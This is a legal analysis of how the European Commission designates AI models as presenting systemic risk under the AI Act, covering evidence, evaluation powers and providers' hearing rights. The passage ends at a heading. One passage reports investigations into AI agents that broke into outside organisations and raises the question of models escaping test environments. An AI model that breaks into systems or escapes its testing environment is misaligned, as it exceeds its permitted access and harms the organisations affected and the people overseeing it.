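# Due process and judicial review when the EU designates an AI model as presenting systemic risk

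## What it means to designate an AI model, and who decides

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its fifth chapter covers the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents, and places heavier duties on the providers of a small class of them, those with "systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the market. A model normally enters the class because its provider used a very large amount of computing power to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model, which means adding it to the class by decision, even if it was trained with less computing power. The Commission bases that decision on its own assessment of what the model can do or how widely people use it. The provider can dispute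 the designation, first before the Commission and then in the EU courts.

The Commission would usually have to designate a model before any harm has occurred, and with incomplete knowledge of the model. The provider knows far more and may well disagree, and procedural rights give it ways to do so. Each right takes the Commission time to respect and adds a ground on which the decision could fail in court, but it may also help catch a mistaken designation before the mistake does damage.

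### Models, capabilities and risk

An AI model needs further parts, such as a user interface, before it becomes an AI system that people can use. The European Commission draws this distinction in its guidance for companies, and it goes back to recital 97 of the Act. ChatGPT is a system, and the rules discussed here apply to the OpenAI models it runs on.

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Under Article 3(64), high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant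 impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the chain of products built on the model. The impact must come from either the models' reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists as examples chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

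These definitions depend on one another and ultimately on a comparison with the most advanced models of the day, so the standard changes over time. A model that matched the most advanced ones in 2024 may be ordinary two years later, and a model trained cheaply in 2026 may be more capable than any that existed when legislators wrote the text.

Classification matters because of what follows from it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content; the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* has the list. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and the summary in The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) is short and accurate. The provider must

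- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave),
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks,
- report serious incidents, and
- protect the model against theft and misuse with adequate cybersecurity.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence also lose their Article 53(2) exemption from part of the documentation work, because it does not extend to models with systemic risk. A breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's note.

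### Three routes into the class

A model is classified as presenting systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions in Article 51(1), according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Point (a) covers models with high-impact capabilities, which the Commission or the provider can establish with technical tools, benchmarks and indicators. Point (b) covers models that the Commission has found, by decision, to have equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 52 sets out the procedure, and together the two articles create three routes to classification.

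**Notification.** Most models will enter the systemic-risk category through notification, because Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless its provider shows otherwise. A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation with decimal numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six of them for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is just under the threshold, and 1.2 × 10^25 to train on 20 trillion, which is over it. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so the duty can arise during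 training. The provider may argue in the notification that its model is an exception. If it doesn't, the classification follows from the law itself, without a Commission decision.

**Designation of a model the provider failed to notify.** Some providers will miss or ignore the duty to notify. Under the last sentence of Article 52(1), as shown on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission may designate a model presenting systemic risks if it becomes aware of the model without having been notified. In the ordinary case, officials have to establish or estimate how much compute was used to train the model. The question has a numerical answer, though finding it may be hard if the provider doesn't share information.

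Under Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) of the AI Act, the Commission may designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not the compute presumption applies. These criteria include the size of the training data, the number of users and the tools the model can operate. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal and reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office, the Commission's AI department. According to the Commission's question-and-answer document *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the purpose is to capture models whose impact equals that of the most advanced ones.

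Only qualitative designation depends on open-ended judgment. The recital accompanying this power, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, calls for an "overall assessment" of the criteria. Neither the recital nor the two articles assign weights to the criteria or set a score at which a model qualifies. The Commission's guidance for companies adds that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive", but does not specify when. Two competent officials with the same file could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the law. Because the Commission "may" designate, it can also decline to designate a model that qualifies.

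Notification can also require some judgment. A model could in principle meet point (a) on benchmark results alone, with less than 10^25 operations, and someone would then have to decide which benchmarks count. But that judgment concerns only whether the model matches the most advanced ones, whereas under point (b) the Commission may also rely on impact. A provider whose model has many users but modest capabilities might argue that reach alone is not enough, because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. No EU court has ruled on that argument.

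How often the Commission needs the qualitative route depends partly on where the compute threshold is set. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 technology that tens of models would soon cross, and reported that the Commission had not committed to updating it although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Article 51(3) requires an update when one is necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional, while more efficient training allows small but exceptional models to stay below it. If the Commission raised the threshold, models below the new level would lose the presumption, and the Commission would have to evaluate their capabilities or designate them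 individually to keep them in the class.

### The ChatGPT designation, a different kind of decision

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA governs online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Search engines must publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, and those numbers show whether they meet the threshold. If they do, Article 33 of the DSA requires the Commission to designate them.

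Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, called the designation "a fairly simple calculation", and the numbers support that description. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold. The Commission used the company's figure, but it publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). PPC Land also reports that a platform can lose its designation if its user numbers fall below the threshold. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025.

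The Commission did exercise some legal judgment in deciding what kind of service ChatGPT is. It treated ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that answers prompts partly by searching the web, and therefore as a search engine. A platform label would have brought protection from liability, according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. But the Commission did not have to find that ChatGPT, or any model behind it, was dangerous or unusually capable.

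The two laws also attach their duties to different things. A DSA designation applies to a service and is based on the people who use it to search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these people are only "a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU, and leave open whether the duties will reach the rest of the chat function as a "related system". ChatGPT would keep its DSA status even if OpenAI replaced every model behind it, and other companies' services would not gain that status by licensing the same models. Classification under the AI Act applies to the model itself, whichever service uses it, and a model with very few users could be classified on its capabilities alone.

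OpenAI does not appear to have sued. A spokesperson told PYMNTS (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*) that the company was preparing to meet the additional requirements, and no court challenge had been reported by early December 2026. The time limit for a challenge, two months and ten days from notification, probably expired in November. Notices of new cases appear some weeks after filing, so a claim filed just before the deadline might not be public yet.

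### The Commission decides, the AI Office prepares

A provider facing qualitative designation under the AI Act would deal mostly with the AI Office, but the decision legally belongs to the Commission. The Office's staff follow the market, question providers and test models, and they would assemble the case for a designation. They also receive alerts from the scientific panel, which can prompt a designation but cannot make one. Article 3(47) of the Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and adds that every reference to the Office is to be read as a reference to the Commission. WSGR Data Advisor describes the Commission as holding the enforcement powers and "acting through" the Office.

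A provider who goes to court sues the Commission, because the AI Office has no legal personality. The European Chemicals Agency, by contrast, appears in court under its own name when a company challenges one of its decisions. The DSA works the same way as the AI Act. When X.AI Holdings challenged the Commission's decision of 5 December 2025 against the social network X, *Case T-120/26* (2026), the notice in the Official Journal of the European Union, named the Commission as defendant, although a specialist department had prepared the file.

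The General Court first hears a company's challenge to a Commission decision and examines both the facts and the law. The Court of Justice hears appeals against the General Court's judgments, but only on points of law.

The General Court already reviews designation questions under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on large platform companies ("gatekeepers"). In September 2026, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026), it found no error in the Commission's view that Microsoft's Edge browser was not an important gateway between businesses and users, even though Microsoft had met the law's numerical thresholds. Because that judgment concerns browsers and a different statute, it applies to AI models only by analogy, as does nearly all the case law a provider could cite.

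### Enforcement in December 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, impose fines, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

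The AI Office still took its first formal step quickly. On 24 August 2026 it sent providers requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. More than 30 companies received a request, according to GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*, but the Commission declined to name them. By mid-October the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had broken into outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that the incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from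 a testing environment. One reason for doubt is the research exception in the definition of a general-purpose model.

The AI Office does this work with a small staff. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 people in July, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research and advocacy organisation, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the few companies that develop the most capable models. That is sensible, but it would leave little time for models below the compute threshold, which are the ones that need a qualitative designation. The 60-member scientific panel could partly fill this gap through its alerts, but it is only starting. Its second regular meeting, the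 first in person, took place on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list appears to be public yet, though the AI Office must have a working idea of which models belong on it, because it has sent their providers extra questions. The Commission does not seem to have announced any qualitative designation. The duty to publish is limited by the need to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so the Commission could conceivably have designated a model without announcing it, but a provider with reason to object would probably have said so publicly. No provider has yet had occasion to test Article 52(4) in court, so its limits have to be worked out from the text of the Act, the general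 principles of EU law and the judgments on platforms, chemicals and banks.

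## Assembling the evidence for a designation

The Commission starts a qualitative designation with little information. A provider whose model falls below the compute threshold usually does not have to notify anyone, so the AI Office has to find the model itself, learn enough about it to apply the criteria in Annex XIII, and compare it with the most advanced models on the market. The Act gives the Commission strong powers to demand information and test models, but legislators wrote them mainly to supervise providers whose duties are already clear. It is unclear whether the Commission may also use these powers to find out which duties a provider has, and the quality of the evidence depends in large part on the answer.

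### What starts a case

The Commission can begin gathering evidence on its own initiative, without any formal step. Its staff might notice a model through published test results, a complaint or press coverage.

The scientific panel can also start a case with a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may send one when it has reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification in Article 51. This is a low standard, since the panel does not have to prove its case. The alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and include any other information the panel considers relevant.

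The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the panel, requires a simple majority of members to approve an alert, currently 31 of 60. The panel's rules of procedure may provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object in time. Any member may start preparing an alert, but the Commission pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who chooses to investigate an obscure model does so unpaid.

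Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or demand measures from the provider. If it does none of these, it must close the alert. If the Office asks for more detail, the two weeks start when it receives the completed version. If it takes any of the three steps, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and the panel's secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on the measures. The Office's options do not include designation. Read literally, the regulation would therefore require it to close an alert that was convincing enough to make further inquiry unnecessary, and the Commission would then have to designate the model on its own initiative.

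The Act itself contains a second mismatch. Article 52(4), the designation power, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. But recital 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* reproduces, describes alerts as a way to flag models that should possibly be classified. Article 51(1)(b) also refers to alerts without distinguishing between the grounds. A provider could argue that an alert on the wrong ground cannot support a designation. The argument would probably fail, since the Commission can designate a model without an alert, but the panel could avoid it by citing both grounds whenever the facts allow.

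The alert system started slowly. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts to monitor models between August 2025 and August 2026, while it lacked full investigative powers. But the Commission did not appoint the scientific panel's members until 1 June 2026, ten months into that period, according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026).

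### Powers written for compliance

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation that a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the power to request information as the first of three powers designed to escalate.

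According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model for two purposes. It may assess compliance when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or investigate the systemic risks of models "with systemic risk".

Neither article mentions classification, which matters when a model has not yet been designated. Its provider may be fully compliant, because the additional duties begin only with designation. Asking for user numbers to decide on designation is therefore not a compliance check. Nor can the Office investigate the model as one "with systemic risk", because that status is in dispute. On a strict reading, the Commission would have to designate a model before it could test whether designation was justified.

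The text offers several ways out of this circle, none of which a court has examined.

- **Existing documentation.** In Article 91 the words about compliance seem to qualify only the "additional information". The Commission can therefore arguably request existing documentation for any purpose under the Act. Annex XI requires that documentation to cover parameters, modalities, training data and compute, which would supply evidence on four of the seven designation criteria. It helps less with open-source models, whose providers may be exempt from drawing it up.
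- **The duty to notify.** A provider must notify any model with high-impact capabilities, even one below the compute threshold. Checking whether it should have done so is a compliance question, which opens both Article 91 and Article 92. If the tests confirmed the suspicion, the Commission could designate the model as one that the provider had failed to notify. Reach creates no duty to notify, so this route does not extend to user numbers.
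- **An alert.** After a qualified alert, Article 90(2) lets the Commission use its powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the panel suspects that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, the matter is classification.
- **A request from the panel.** Article 91(3) allows the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its tasks, and artificialintelligenceact.eu lists advice on classification among them. A rapporteur needs the support of a third of the members, 20 out of 60, and must show that the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office can refuse. This route yields documents and answers, but no access to the model.

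The alert is the best of these. A provider would reply that Article 90(2) allows the powers to be used only on the terms that Articles 91 and 92 already set. But on that reading, an alert that a model meets Article 51 would often have no effect, and EU judges tend to avoid readings that deprive a provision of effect. So the AI Office has a good reason to want an alert even when it could act without one.

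Without an alert or a plausible compliance question, the Office can use only voluntary answers, public documents and tests that any customer could run. If it issued a compulsory request anyway, the provider could refuse and contest the fine, or answer and later object to the use of the answers. EU competition law lets the Commission use information only for the purpose for which it collected it, and the provider would argue for the same rule by analogy. If the Commission designated a model on weak public evidence, it could not save the decision by evaluating the model afterwards, even though its power to evaluate would then be beyond doubt, because the EU courts judge a decision on the facts as they stood when the institution adopted it.

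### How an evaluation would work

If the Commission does have the power to evaluate, it can demand very broad access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details in Articles 2 to 4. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. Access can include the source code, the hosting infrastructure and the weights, which are the numerical values that a model acquires in training. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. The provider must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, such as slow connections or tight query limits.

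Evaluators can find out more about a model when they have access to its weights. Through an ordinary interface, they see only the answers the provider lets the model give, and they can infer little from a refusal about what the model could do. With the weights, they can train the model not to refuse, adapt it to a task and inspect its internal states.

The Commission may also require the provider to disable logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent necessary for the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. With logs, a provider could see the test questions and train the model to handle them. Without them, the provider cannot reconstruct the tests from its own records and depends on the Commission's notes, so its later access to the file becomes more important.

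Outside experts would probably do much of the work. The Commission can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier appointments by the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies a candidate. Applying them strictly would shrink an already small field, because people who can test advanced models often learned how by working for the companies that build them.

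Providers can send reasoned observations about an expert but will find it hard to have the expert removed. The Commission may, but need not, end an appointment if a provider's observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert fails the criteria. The threshold is lower for a change in the expert's circumstances, which needs only to cast serious doubt on the expert's independence. Articles 3 and 4 contain no rule pausing the evaluation while the Commission considers an objection.

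A provider has a more promising objection if a panel member votes for an alert and the Commission then appoints that member to test the model. The panel's rules require the Commission to check whether the appointment would compromise the expert's current work for the panel, but not whether that work has already given the expert a settled view of the model. The provider could rely on the general duty of impartiality in Article 41 of the EU Charter. The Commission can easily avoid the problem by appointing someone else.

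The AI Office is still working out how external evaluations should be done. On 27 November 2026, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, it invited experts to a January workshop on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access like that of its staff. It asked what qualifications and access these evaluators need and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* concerns an earlier workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. Both workshops are about models with systemic risk, so neither settles what evaluators may do with a model whose status is undecided.

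### The seven criteria

Annex XIII, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13*, lists seven criteria that the Commission "shall take into account". The Commission can give a criterion little weight, but skipping one would be an error. If it has no data on user numbers, for example, it should record that and explain why the other evidence suffices.

The number of parameters, criterion (a), is the easiest to establish. A provider knows it exactly, and anyone can count the parameters of a model with public weights. But it is a poor guide to capability, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one so that it performs far better than its size suggests.

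Criterion (b) is the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens. A provider can count tokens, but the count depends on how the provider splits the data into tokens and whether it includes repeated passes over the same material. Quality has no accepted unit. Since better data can make up for having less of it, a small and carefully selected dataset may count in favour of designation.

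Criterion (c) is training compute, which remains relevant below the threshold. The Commission may measure it in operations or infer it from cost, time or energy use. Under Recital 111, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. It excludes the computation a model uses to reason through a problem after release, though this can greatly improve the answers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Inside the EU’s headache to designate AI models ‘with systemic risk’* that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and more efficient computation were already undermining compute as the main test before the rules applied.

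Under criterion (d), the Commission considers a model's input and output modalities, such as text, images or biological sequences, which are easy to observe. The criterion also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for high-impact capabilities in each modality, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted any. Outside experts have written proposals for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, but the editors of these proposals acknowledge that many of the underlying problems still lack a widely accepted solution.

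Criterion (e) covers benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks a model can do without additional training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. This criterion is the closest to the legal test but the hardest to measure reliably. Benchmarks are standard sets of problems with known answers, and a model may score well because it is capable or because the problems were in its training data. Autonomy and tool use also depend on the software around the model. A provider can object that a web browser or code interpreter is part of the system, not the model the Commission is designating.

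The remaining criteria concern reach. Under (f), a high impact on the internal market is presumed once a model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. This wording covers businesses that could use the model but don't. The presumption establishes only this criterion and does not decide the overall assessment. Criterion (g), the number of registered end-users, has no threshold. Registration is a convenient measure for a chatbot with accounts, but it misses people who use the model through another company's product and those who run downloaded weights without registering with the developer.

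*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a cleaner definition of reach, the number of people who interact directly with a model. Providers above certain thresholds would report monthly users, counting access through both user interfaces and programming interfaces. That would make models easier to compare, but Annex XIII counts registered users. The Commission could amend the criteria by delegated act under Article 52(4), which would be safer than reading "registered" as "monthly active".

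### Equivalent to what?

The evidence must show that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", as Article 51(1)(b) requires. Point (a) refers to high-impact capabilities, which the Act measures against the most advanced models. Recital 111 suggests a lower standard, under which the model's capabilities or impact need only be equivalent to those that the compute threshold captures. The gap between the two standards has widened as training runs have grown. A provider will insist on the article, and since a recital cannot override an operative provision, the Commission would be wise to compare the model with the leading ones. It can still argue that an "equivalent" model may fall somewhat short of them, because otherwise a designated model would have to be more capable than many that are classified through the compute presumption.

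The word "impact" causes more trouble, because point (a) describes no impact that could serve as a comparison. Recital 111 again helps the Commission by treating a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues conclude that taking reach into account is legally feasible. They are concerned with political, social and cultural biases that hardly matter in one conversation but may shift opinion across millions, and they write that such risks do not require a highly capable model. This is a good reason to regulate popular models, but in court it would support the provider's argument from Article 3(65) that reach alone is not enough. The Commission would have a stronger case if it used reach as additional evidence against a model whose capabilities are already close to the best.

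Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the definition for its focus on the most advanced models. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when it comes from such models. They point out that systemic risk in finance arises from interactions between institutions and can't be determined from the properties of a single institution. Because they are criticising the current law, a provider could cite the paper as evidence of how narrow the present definition is.

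The better reading of the Act is that the Commission need not prove systemic risk separately once it has shown equivalent capabilities. Article 51(1) supports this reading, since a model "shall be classified" if it meets either condition. The case for separate proof rests on Article 52(2), under which the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk. A model can therefore have the capabilities without the risk. But the absence of risk is an exception that the provider must demonstrate, and the Act does not expressly extend that exception to qualitative designations. A careful Commission would still describe at least one way the model could cause serious harm at scale, because a court that required separate proof would annul a decision without that description.

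### ESM3, a model that designs proteins

ESM3, a family of protein models from EvolutionaryScale, is a difficult case for the criteria. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue that regulating ESM3 is desirable because it could help someone develop a biological weapon. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that the model could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They based these subjective ratings on the model's documentation and ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers consider biological tools unlikely to add much real-world risk.

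The family has versions with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters, and anyone can download the smallest. Qureshi and colleagues report that EvolutionaryScale trained this open version on 771 billion tokens with 1.07 × 10^24 operations. These figures are inconsistent. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training needed about 6 × 1.4 × 10^9 × 7.71 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations, about 165 times fewer than reported. The higher figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version, which would imply a little over two passes through the data.

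| Criterion | ESM3 | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4, 7 or 98 billion | Weak for the open version |
| (b) Training data | 771 billion tokens of protein data | Hard to compare with tokens of text |
| (c) Compute | Probably 1.07 × 10^24 for the largest version and 6.5 × 10^21 for the open one | About a tenth of the threshold, and less than a thousandth |
| (d) Modalities | Protein sequence, structure and function | Strong, because the Annex names biological sequences |
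| (e) Capabilities | Leading results in protein design, several tasks with little retraining, not an autonomous agent | Strong within biology, but without a common measure for general models |
| (f) Business users | No figure in the paper | EvolutionaryScale could count customers of its online service |
| (g) Registered end-users | No figure in the paper | Registrations would miss people who run downloaded copies |

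On this evidence the Commission would have to rely on criteria (d) and (e), and it would struggle to show that ESM3's capabilities are equivalent to those of the leading models. ESM3 may be better than every general model at designing proteins, but it can't write a program or hold a conversation. The Act does not specify whether superiority in one dangerous field is equivalent to the leading models' broad capabilities.

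The case could well fail before a judge reached that question. Annex XIII applies only to general-purpose models. Under the indicative test in the Commission's guidelines, as Qureshi and colleagues quote them, such a model is trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the guidelines, language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines list models of weather patterns and physical systems as examples outside the definition. ESM3 processes no human language, so it fails that part of the test. Qureshi and colleagues count the open version as passing the compute threshold, but on the corrected figure it falls short of that too.

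The Commission could respond that its guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment and state that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It could also cite Recital 98, under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on large amounts of data, should be considered general. Legislators, it could add, would hardly have mentioned biological sequences in Annex XIII if no model that handles them could qualify. EvolutionaryScale could reply that the reference still makes sense if it applies to a language model that also reads and writes genetic code. It could also argue that the EU courts have required the Commission to justify departures from its published guidelines in competition cases, and that the same rule would apply here by analogy.

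Qureshi and colleagues consider designation the easiest short-term remedy and would prefer to combine it with revised guidelines, which could follow soon after. Revising the guidelines first would be safer, because the Commission would not then have to defend a first designation that contradicts its own published view of what a general-purpose model is. It can revise them without anyone's consent.

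### Where a provider would attack

With an ordinary language model the provider could not dispute generality, so it would turn to the measurements.

During a six-month evaluation, newer models may overtake the competitors to which the model is being compared. Old benchmarks make the comparison even less reliable, because once all the leading models score close to 100 percent, a smaller model can match them on the test while remaining far behind on harder work. The Commission needs tests that still separate the leading models from the rest, and it should run them on both groups shortly before it decides.

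Elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance, can distort the comparison in either direction. Poor prompts or missing tools make a model look weaker than it is, which may lead the Commission to overlook a dangerous one. A provider facing designation would look for evidence that elicitation made its model look too strong relative to others. Suppose a model solves a problem in 20 percent of single attempts. If evaluators allow ten independent attempts and count any success, the rate rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. Comparing that rate with a competitor's published single-attempt score would suggest an equivalence that doesn't exist. Evaluators with access to weights face a larger version of this problem, because they can fine-tune the model under investigation but may have only ordinary access to the models they compare it with.

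Inferred compute is open to challenge because it depends heavily on assumptions. Outsiders can estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their maximum speed, the training time and the share of maximum speed achieved in practice. Ten thousand chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days. At a quarter of their maximum speed, they would perform 6.5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. At half speed, they would perform 1.3 × 10^25, which is above it. Few outsiders know the true share, and the ESM3 figures show how easily a number for one version of a model can be attributed to another. The provider can correct the estimate from its own records, although doing so may prove the Commission's case.

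User counts are open to dispute because companies usually publish them for a service rather than a model. A company may send different questions to different models within a service, or replace a model without telling users. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT's search function, for example, does not show how many people used any particular model. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of users, since one person may have several accounts and a business account may serve thousands of employees. To rely on criteria (f) and (g), the Commission would need the provider's own records for each model, which are the records it has the weakest power to demand before designation.

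## Hearing the provider before the decision

A provider that sees the Commission's evidence can often correct errors in it quickly. If officials have attributed a large model's compute to a smaller model from the same provider, an engineer with the training records can show the mistake in an afternoon. But Article 52(4) does not require the Commission to disclose its evidence, give notice, issue draft findings or allow time for a reply. The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 has detailed rules on hearings and access to documents, but only for model evaluations and proceedings that may end in a fine.

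The two EU laws on platforms are more explicit. Article 33(4) of the DSA gives a provider 10 working days to comment on the Commission's preliminary findings if the Commission bases a designation on information other than the user numbers the provider has published. Under Article 34 of the DMA, a company facing designation as a gatekeeper on qualitative grounds has at least 14 days. The Commission's lawyers could therefore argue that legislators left a hearing out of the AI Act's designation procedure on purpose. That argument would probably fail, because the right to be heard doesn't depend on the AI Act.

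### The Charter and Article 94

Article 41(2)(a) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person, including a company, the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A designation is individual because it concerns one provider's model, and adverse because it brings the duties of Article 55 of the AI Act, exposes the provider to fines for breaching them, and ends the documentation exemption for open-source models. The Charter ranks with the EU treaties and above ordinary legislation, and the Court of Justice has long applied the right even where the legislation does not mention it. No court has yet confirmed that the right applies to the designation of AI models, but this is about as settled as any legal point about qualitative designation.

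The Commission has to tell the provider which facts and criteria it intends to rely on, allow enough time for a useful answer, and examine that answer carefully. It need not send a draft of the decision or hold an oral hearing. The Charter doesn't specify how many days the provider must have to respond. In *Sopropé* (2008), a customs dispute involving a Portuguese shoe importer, the Court of Justice accepted that 8 to 15 days could be enough in principle and left the national court to check whether it was enough in the circumstances.

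Earlier contact with the AI Office is not necessarily a hearing. Suppose a provider answered questions about its registered users, believing that the Office was conducting a market survey. It has supplied evidence but has had no chance to explain why those users should be given little weight. If the Commission wants to rely on earlier exchanges, it should be able to produce a letter informing the provider that it was considering a designation and on what grounds.

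Article 94 of the AI Act may provide a firmer minimum. It extends to providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on checking products already on the market. Under Article 18, an authority must give a company at least 10 working days to comment before taking a measure, unless an urgent need to protect health, safety or another public interest covered by the legislation makes that impossible. An authority that acts without a hearing must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

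The better argument is that Article 94 applies to designations. Article 18 covers "any measure, decision or order" under EU product legislation, and Article 94 contains no exception for classification. The Commission could argue that Article 18 was meant for orders to fix, withdraw or recall a product, which a designation does not do. Article 94 also appears in the chapter on supervision and enforcement, whereas the power to designate appears in the chapter on general-purpose models. But Article 88, which opens the same part of the Act as Article 94, gives the Commission the task of supervising and enforcing the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including the article on designation. It would also be strange to guarantee 10 working days before a minor corrective order but nothing definite before the decision that creates the heavier duties.

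No court has ruled on the point, and the Commission has little reason to provoke a ruling when ten working days is only two weeks. If it allows less time without a pressing reason, the provider can rely on Article 94 as well as the Charter.

### Borrowing from the fining procedure

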